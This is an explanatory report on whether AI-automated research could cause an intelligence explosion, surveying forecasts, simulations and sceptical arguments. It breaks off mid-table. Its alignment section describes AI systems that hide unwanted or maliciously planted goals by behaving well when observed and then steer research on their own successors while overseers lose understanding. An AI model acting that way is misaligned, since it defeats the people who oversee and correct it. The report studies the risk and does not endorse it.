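# The intelligence explosion and the safety of superhuman AI built in months

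## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI so quickly that years of progress at the recent pace fit into months or less. It could end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For decades, the idea was a subject for mathematicians and philosophers, but it has since become a company target. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The paper reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

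### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that greatly outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. If people can design the first such machine, a better designer should be able to design a better one. That machine can then repeat the step, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to people how to stay in control of it. Many quotations of the passage leave out this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

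Versions of the idea appeared before 1965. According to Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, and Good described the mechanism in 1959. Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity* restated the argument for philosophers as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. David Thorstad counts the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among the argument's other defenders.

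Good left out a premise about how long each new design takes. Machines could keep designing better machines without an explosion if each design took at least as long as the last. Suppose that designing ability doubles with each generation and that the first doubling takes twelve months. If each doubling is as hard as the last, it takes half as long. The intervals are then 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, so there is an explosion. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, the added difficulty cancels the added ability, and every doubling takes twelve months. If each is three times as hard, the intervals lengthen from 12 months to 18, 27 and then about 40.

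The argument therefore requires each improvement to make the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it. Philosophers call a version of this assumption the proportionality thesis. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) challenges Good's "unquestionably" on the same grounds, arguing that the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or if some other input limits the loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the idea's best-known proponents, had already treated this as an open question. In the abstract that accompanies MIRI's *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013), he called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked each side to write down its return-on-investment curves, so that everyone could see which ones past observations already rule out.

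Present-day versions of the argument also require less than Good's, which relied on a machine better than humans at everything. They require only full automation of AI research, meaning AI systems that can do every task of AI research and engineering at least as well as human staff, at no greater cost. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research.

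### What AI progress is made of

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or earn high scores on practice tasks. The amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, but they warn that data on models since 2024 are scarce.

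Most of a developer's research compute goes into experiments. Researchers try an idea on small models, then on larger ones, before using it in a full training run, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments.

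Data is another input. Early language models learned from raw web text. Developers now filter that text heavily, add text written by other models, and build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the procedure for training it, are also an input.

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of improving data and algorithms, and the number of staff at leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year. Toner and colleagues divide this work roughly by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets. So far, AI systems help most with the engineering. Full automation would have to cover the scientists' work too,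 including judging which ideas are worth trying.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers usually compare improvements as different as a cleaner dataset and a new network design by how much training compute each one saves.

Suppose a model needs 300 units of training compute to pass a certain exam. A year later, researchers with better methods train a model that passes the same exam with 100 units. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a given capability requires, has tripled. Over the same year, the developer's training budget grew from 300 units to 1,200. The developer can now train a model as good as one that would have taken 3,600 units with the old methods. Its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is therefore 3,600 units. This is a twelvefold rise, with a factor of four from more hardware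 and a factor of three from better methods. Without new chips, the training budget would have stayed at 300 units and effective compute would only have tripled.

Most models of an intelligence explosion have relied on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to a February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho has since raised his best guess to about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also of February 2026.

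The two numbers measure different things. In pre-training, the early stage of training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and to reason through problems before answering. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while the tenfold guess covers the whole stack, including post-training, which has brought large gains. The first reasoning models needed about a tenth of the compute to reach a given score on some science and mathematics tests. But the difference in scope probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In a 2025 paper that still mostly reflects pre-training, Ho and other colleagues got sixfold with their main method and twentyfold with another.

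These figures are all imprecise. Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times a year around the tenfold guess, and the 2024 estimate has a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64. Analysts have to infer the rate from released models whose training compute is often secret, and some comparisons give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5 to the twelfth power, or more than 200 million times. Comparing OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gives a steadier estimate of two- to fivefold a year. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad exam called MMLU. The evidence supports an estimate no more precise than "several times a year".

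It is also unclear how much of this growth comes from new ideas. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came nearly six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year its methods would have to be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds that hard to reconcile with two designs that look fairly similar. Better data may account for much of the gap. Some gains also grow with the size of the training run. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small training scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. An old invention like this can therefore add to apparent progress when developers scale up, even if nobody has discovered anything new. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not count on that part of the trend.

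### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three ways AI can feed back into its own improvement. The delays involved differ greatly among the three.

In the software feedback loop, AI improves algorithms, data and post-training methods, and the better AI that results improves them further. This doesn't require new chips. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though developers can apply post-training improvements much sooner.

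In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses. Better chips allow bigger training runs and more AI researchers. But a new design takes months to reach the factories, which then need many more months to make enough chips to matter.

The chip production loop needs robots as well as thinking. Machines would increase the number of chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories. A new factory takes years to build.

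Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect training data by recording their own staff doing it. Much chip expertise is passed on through apprenticeship inside other firms, and robotics has advanced slowly. The loops' effects would also combine, so a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself might do so once chips were improving too. The software loop could move fastest, but Forethought roughly estimates only a 50 per cent chance that it would accelerate without help from the others, compared with 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

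A commercial loop is also already running, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more compute. It moves only as fast as investment and construction. People who worry about an explosion within months nearly always mean the software loop, which could run inside a single company on chips it already owns.

### What the terms mean

People use "recursive self-improvement", a term Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s, more loosely than "intelligence explosion". The evaluation organisation METR found at least three uses. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any feedback from AI into AI development. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic mean a technology that improves itself with no human involvement. Recursive self-improvement has been happening for years by the first definition but has not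 started by the third, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it is under way.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a strict mathematical sense, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The series of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months above is an example, since it fits infinitely many doublings into two years. They distinguish this from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while human labour and computing power stay fixed. Others, including Forethought, just mean that AI progress becomes very fast.

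This report uses the term in the practical sense of its opening definition, in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. No real process reaches infinity, and safety depends on how much changes before people can react. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1,700 in three years. An AI-driven jump of that size within six months would be an intelligence explosion, even if progress then stalled. A self-sustaining acceleration that took decades to gather speed would not count until it was compressing years of progress into months.

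### Alignment and the two disputes

Good's remark about a docile machine has grown into a research field called alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody can check. Most of the difficulty is in ensuring this when behaviour goes unchecked, because developers train systems on behaviour they can observe and score, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well under those conditions. Several participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe worried that unwanted goals might arise by accident in training or that a malicious actor might plant them. If a system with such goals were doing the research on its own successors, it could steer that research towards those goals, while the people nominally in charge understood less of the work and had less time to review it.

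Two disputes follow, one of them about speed. The workshop's participants tended to fall into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability and the other expecting a plateau short of that. Each could explain away the other's evidence. For example, when a model had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, one camp saw a basic limit and the other saw poor software tools that would soon be fixed. Participants still broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

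The other dispute is about what to do. One proposal is to put the automated researchers and a large share of the computing power to work on alignment as soon as the researchers are good enough to help. The main alternative is to pause before or at that point until people understand the systems better. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

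## The case that automated research would compress years into months

People who expect an explosion within months start from the fact that AI systems can be copied. It takes decades to train one human scientist, but a company that has trained an AI system to do a scientist's job can run as many copies as its chips allow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the step from fully automated AI researchers to vastly superhuman systems to take about a year, though he thought it might take only a few months or as long as a few years.

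### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner argues that AI researchers do their whole job on computers, so the obstacles sceptics often point to, clumsy robots and biology's need for laboratories, would not delay the start of an explosion. He adds that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple, such as adding the input of a network's layer back to its output. Extrapolating from progress up to 2024, he thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

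He then estimates how many of these researchers a developer could run in 2027 on the chips that serve its products. He supposes tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about a dollar an hour. At OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo when he wrote, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Thirty million chips would therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of about 100 million researchers working day and night.

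The estimate assumes that the far more capable models of 2027 would cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. Aschenbrenner bases this on GPT-4 in 2024 already being cheaper to use than the much weaker GPT-3 was at its release. The figure used for the rate of human thought is little more than a guess about inner speech. But even if the total were a hundred times too high, there would still be a million automated researchers, far more than the few hundred people who did this work at a leading company.

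They could also think faster than people. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can exchange k³ copies of a model for one that runs k² times as fast, so 125 copies could be exchanged for one that runs 25 times as fast. Starting from models that think at five times human speed, Aschenbrenner arrives at about a million researchers at roughly 100 times human speed. That million looks several times too high, because his 100 million researcher-equivalents already count a fast copy as several people. He expects the automated researchers to make up for the lost copies quickly by finding more efficient ways to run themselves, as human researchers did when they made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash about ten times as fast as the original GPT-4 within a year or so.

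Together, these amount to roughly a millionfold increase in research effort, but Aschenbrenner expects them to speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold. Algorithmic efficiency had been roughly tripling every year, so a decade of progress would multiply it by about 100,000. Compressing that decade into one year would produce a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a bright secondary-school pupil. The new jump would start from systems as good as expert researchers. He credits better algorithms with about half of the growth in effective compute, so a decade of algorithmic progress equals about five years of AI progress overall.

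### What could hold them back

Aschenbrenner assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold because of bottlenecks. He considers compute the most important one, since the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers would, and most of them might spend their time waiting. He thinks they could still get ten times as much out of each chip. They could test ideas on small models, and by then a training cluster could complete 100,000 runs the size of GPT-4's in a year. They could also check their code so carefully that experiments worked the first time, and run only the most informative ones. Colleagues at AI companies told him that this would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

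Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised what Aschenbrenner calls perhaps the most compelling counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, but roughly a thousand people inside the leading companies produce most of the algorithmic progress in the best models. Bradbury thinks this is because academics lack compute, which suggests that extra researchers add little without it. Aschenbrenner replies that until recently most academics didn't work on language models, that they don't know what the companies' researchers know, and that they can't think at a hundred times human speed. These are good reasons to distrust the comparison, but the claim that automated researchers would be ten times as productive with the same chips is still a judgement.

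Partial automation is another obstacle, because if AI does 70 per cent of a job, the remaining 30 per cent soon limits the overall speed. Aschenbrenner agrees, and expects the last few tasks to cause a delay of perhaps two years. In his slower timeline, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by three times or more in 2027–28, when it does more than 90 per cent of the work, and by ten times or more in 2028–29.

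He also doubts that algorithms are near their limits, since people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI models need. Ideas get harder to find, but algorithmic efficiency had grown about a hundredfold in four years while research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold improvement lets a company run a hundred times as many automated researchers, it gains far more labour than it needs for the next improvement. Even if returns are lower, he expects a very large one-off jump, because a millionfold increase in research effort far exceeds any increase needed so far to keep progress on trend.

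### Three imaginary companies

Because so much depends on the tenfold figure, Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, and the forecaster Eli Lifland looked for another way to think about it. Most people have poor intuitions about what many fast researchers could do, so in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower, fewer and less talented. They compare three companies with the same total computing, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chip.

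| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

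Working time is the time that the staff experience. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. To them the chips seem to run very slowly, which is why the table gives them so few. SlowCorp's staff, by contrast, have a huge number of chips and only a week to decide how to use them.

Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. Both companies have the same amount of computing, so the tenfold difference comes from labour. NormalCorp's staff are 50 times as fast as SlowCorp's and 5 times as numerous, while AutomatedCorp's are 50 times as fast as NormalCorp's and 50 times as numerous. If adding labour speeds up progress about as much as removing it slows progress down, AutomatedCorp should improve algorithms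 at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about twenty times.

The argument therefore depends on symmetry. One reason to doubt it is that people get in each other's way, so the 200,000th researcher adds less than the 800th. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by making the increase in numbers ten times as large as the cut. Another is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips. A wheat farmer who loses nearly all her water loses most of her crop, but getting a hundred times more water than she needs won't help much. Greenblatt answers that the compute available for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without labour becoming useless, and that companies can't buy people who think 50 times as fast at any price. He sees no particular reason to think that today's human researchers are exactly at the point where better labour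 stops helping.

SlowCorp may still look worse than it should, because it is hard to imagine the company without today's methods. Leading developers train models for months, which a company with a week to work could not do. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore such practical problems, but that doesn't fully correct the comparison. If researchers had always been slow and chips abundant, engineers would have automated much more of the tuning and testing long ago. A company from that world would lose less than SlowCorp appears to, and the speed-up inferred for AutomatedCorp would be smaller too. The thought experiment is useful against the view that slower staff would be crippling and faster staff almost worthless, but it can't establish whether the speed-up would be fivefold or twentyfold.

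### Simulating the feedback

We can't infer how long a speed-up will last from its size at the start. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate progress after AI research is fully automated, assuming that a company's stock of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. They define full automation as the point at which the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their simulation, the software feedback loop runs from that point until progress nears a ceiling.

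The simulation has three main parameters. The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves just after full automation than it did in 2020–2024. Returns to research, or r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The distance to the limits of software is how much software can improve before r falls to zero. A less important fourth parameter, p, measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel.

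| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The central equation gives the time each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

With the median values, each doubling initially takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. If r is 3.6, it takes 14 per cent less, and if r is 0.4, it takes 37 per cent more. The simulation also lowers r a little after every doubling, so progress that accelerates at first eventually slows down.

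Davidson and Houlden compared several rough methods before choosing a range for the initial speed-up. Interviewers asked five AI researchers directly, and their answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software. When the researchers estimated separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a speed-up of 28. Interviews for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an intelligence explosion, produced an estimate of 21, and a simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier and weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. For r, they started from a measurement of progress in image recognition and adjusted it up and down to reach 1.2.

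Estimating the limits of software involves the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the automated researchers takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. They think the brain itself is far from optimal, because people live too briefly to learn from much data, little of what they see bears on their work, and evolution could only build learning methods that suit living tissue. They multiply rough guesses for factors like these and conclude that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that would be 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

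Davidson and Houlden then ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges. In 57 per cent of runs, three or more years of overall AI progress took place within one year, and in 41 per cent it took place within four months. For ten or more years of progress, the figures were 18 and 12 per cent. They warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. The results barely changed when they allowed for the time it takes to train new models. They reached the same broad conclusion with a version in which AI gradually speeds up research before full automation.

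The one-year results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so with chips fixed, three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The initial speed-up exceeds six in about 60 per cent of their draws, and in about 17 per cent it exceeds twenty, which is enough for ten years of progress in one. Both figures nearly match the final results because, over a whole year, runs that speed up and runs that slow down roughly balance. The feedback matters more for the four-month results. Three years of progress in four months requires software to improve eighteen times as fast as before. About a fifth of draws start at least that fast, but 41 per cent of runs achieve that much progress in four months. Someone who accepts the initial speed-up but doubts the feedback can therefore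 still expect several years of progress in one year, but would consider that much progress in a few months much less likely.

The field took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think a jump of that size from expert-level systems would produce AI significantly better than people in many fields. Using estimates by Greenblatt, they suggest that six years of progress might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. They don't expect progress to become 30 times as fast over a whole year without a fundamentally new approach to AI. *AI 2027* gives a more aggressive timeline, with about eight months between an AI that matches the best human programmers and one far better than any human AI researcher,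 then another five before superintelligence in every field. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than that.

Their model leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would add to progress. It also assumes that clever labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. People who expect compute to limit the feedback loop dispute this.

### Who expects it, and when

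*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., September 2026) makes a more cautious version of the argument. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They note that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, with further growth possible as the systems improved. They write that preliminary evidence suggests this loop could "radically accelerate AI progress" despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

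The summary published by GovAI, which researches AI governance, gives no probability for this and says only that "some experts" expect full automation within the next few years. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on Axios, adds that the authors think limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. They signed in a personal capacity, so their names show that senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft take the possibility seriously enough to want governments to prepare, but not that the companies expect it to happen.

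Some proponents give dates, mostly for automation. According to The Decoder, Clark said in May 2026 that there was about a 30 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. In *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (2026), the Korean journalist Jeong Seung-pil reported that Chan and colleagues thought AI could, within two years, automate most AI research projects that now take months. Neither forecast covers how fast progress would be afterwards. Aschenbrenner went further in 2024, expecting superintelligence by the end of the decade.

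According to the Future of Life Institute, 53 per cent of machine learning researchers in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 per cent likely. AI Impacts described this as a feedback loop that, once AI had automated most research and development, could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked fewer people but recorded their reasons. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most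 severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path to that automation, in which AI first masters coding and then takes over more and more of the research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Many of the participants who saw a grave risk also had doubts about how fast AI would progress. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to be sceptical of explosive growth. They mentioned limited compute in 11 interviews and limited data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected the first to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that even experts can't recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which would make it difficult to train AI to do so.

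Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Academics said decades of broken promises had made their colleagues sceptical, and one participant said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, which also need to impress investors, and academics may know less about the newest systems. The sample doesn't show how common either view is, because Field and colleagues chose people partly for their work on the subject and only about one in seven of those invited took part.

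## The case that progress speeds up without exploding

Many people who expect AI to take over most AI research still don't expect an explosion. They think that automation will speed up progress, but that each improvement will be harder to find than the last, so the extra speed won't build on itself. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made a detailed version of this case in a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith's blog.

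Naam sorts AI self-improvement into five types. In type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In types 2 to 4, AI works with less and less human help, but improvements get harder to find. Type 5 is a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence, and it requires each improvement to make the next one easier. Naam sees real progress on types 1 and 2, because AI already helps the staff of AI companies and powerful models can train smaller ones. He has seen no clear evidence of type 3, although the Chinese company Alibaba has made strong claims, and certainly none of type 4.

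He does expect AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough, because removing people from the loop doesn't make the next discovery any easier. He estimates that the present loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, and he notes that OpenAI's models still need human help on research tasks much shorter than those their benchmark scores suggest they can handle. If he is right, an AI could build its successor without human help, and an explosion would not necessarily follow.

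### Superhuman where a machine can check the answer

Naam does expect superhuman AI in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that these fields suit AI well because developers can generate training data without marking it by hand. They can have a model produce huge numbers of mathematics problems with solutions, keep only those that pass the check and train the next model on them. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours through this kind of practice. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

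A diplomat's or a business manager's judgement is much harder to check, because the results may take years to appear and experts may still disagree about them. Naam adds that even the best models need far more training data than people do, have trouble learning from experience and fail at tasks people find simple. He therefore sees no reason to assume that an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would also have superhuman judgement.

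Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, and broad ones, which cover the wider range of economically valuable tasks. Suppose a company uses an AI system to make its training software run faster, and a health ministry asks the same system whether to start a new screening programme. The system can time every attempt to speed up the software, so it gets thousands of clear results a day and improves quickly. Evidence on whether its advice to the ministry was good takes ten years to arrive, and even then nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. After a year, the software might run fifty times as fast, which would look like an explosion on a chart of algorithmic efficiency, while the advice was hardly better than before.

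Cunningham and colleagues also consider a case in which AI research itself stalls because AI's skills are too narrow. AI might become excellent at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement, and the kinds it couldn't do would limit the whole research loop. Commercial priorities may widen the gap between narrow and broad skills. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the AI industry used to pursue general intelligence but has converged on coding and AI research.

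People who expect an explosion reply that AI research is itself a checkable field. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, makes this argument and compares AI research to mathematics, which also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas. In the scenario that Transformer describes, automated researchers use these strengths to find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person and can then pick up other fields from very little human data. That would turn a narrow advantage into a broad one within months. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether systems trained on checkable tasks could discover such an algorithm.

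The newest evidence doesn't settle this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November 2026 finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. That weakens Naam's argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

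### Losses that grow with the number of agents

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives a more practical account of what would slow the loop. A lossy process loses something at every step, like making photocopies of photocopies. Lambert thinks models will become central to their own development, but that friction will use up more and more of the gains as companies add agents and computing power.

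Some of the friction arises because the tasks are narrow. AI agents can already lower a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert says more than 90 per cent of the challenge of post-training is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other skills.

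More friction comes from the number of agents. Copies of the same model tend to propose the same ideas, so ten thousand of them repeat much of each other's work. They also need direction. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people get more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem. He illustrates it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

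speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/n)

Here s is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel and n is the number of agents. If s is 90 per cent, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast. Ten thousand make it only just under 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before.

Amdahl's law is a good reason to doubt that a hundred million copies would achieve much more than a million. It is a weaker reply to the claim that AI researchers would think 50 or 100 times as fast as people, because faster thinking also shortens the work that agents can't share, though not the time they spend waiting for experiments. Lambert also expects the politics of allocating compute to slow progress slightly, since people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips.

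Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with teams of agents. Larger teams finish many problems sooner but are not much better at solving harder ones. The obvious counterexample is the Navier–Stokes result, which about 10,000 agents produced by working together for 88 hours. Naam replies that we can't tell from the team's size what the additional agents contributed. A comparison with a hundred agents on the same problem would help, and he admits that data on large teams are scarce.

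### The complexity brake

Lambert borrows part of his argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In 2011, Allen and Mark Greaves disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a technological singularity would arrive by 2045. They argued that science faces a "complexity brake", meaning that the more researchers learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation. Lambert also quotes a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence, because a patent count gives a new kind of button the same weight as the transistor.

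According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen thought that creating the software for human-level AI would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building an equivalent from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that people can simulate systems they don't understand. Language models have since strengthened this objection, because their developers built them without first explaining how the brain works. The objection doesn't apply to Lambert's version of the brake, which concerns the growing complexity of building a leading model. That complexity hasn't stopped progress so far, but companies have been adding staff and chips very quickly.

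### Growth when returns are logarithmic

The computer scientist Ed Felten offered a mathematical version of the case in January 2018, on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He disputed Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The proportionality thesis, as *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes it, holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Felten thinks the increases in design ability could be far smaller.

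Felten's example is computer chess. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line. Felten supposes that designing machines is similar, so that each doubling of a machine's intelligence, I, adds only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to log(I), which rises so slowly that the rate would hardly change from year to year. After a time T, intelligence would have grown roughly in line with T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line.

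The table below compares this with two stronger kinds of feedback. In each row, intelligence starts at 10 units and initially grows by 10 units a year.

| Rate of improvement rises with | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | From 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
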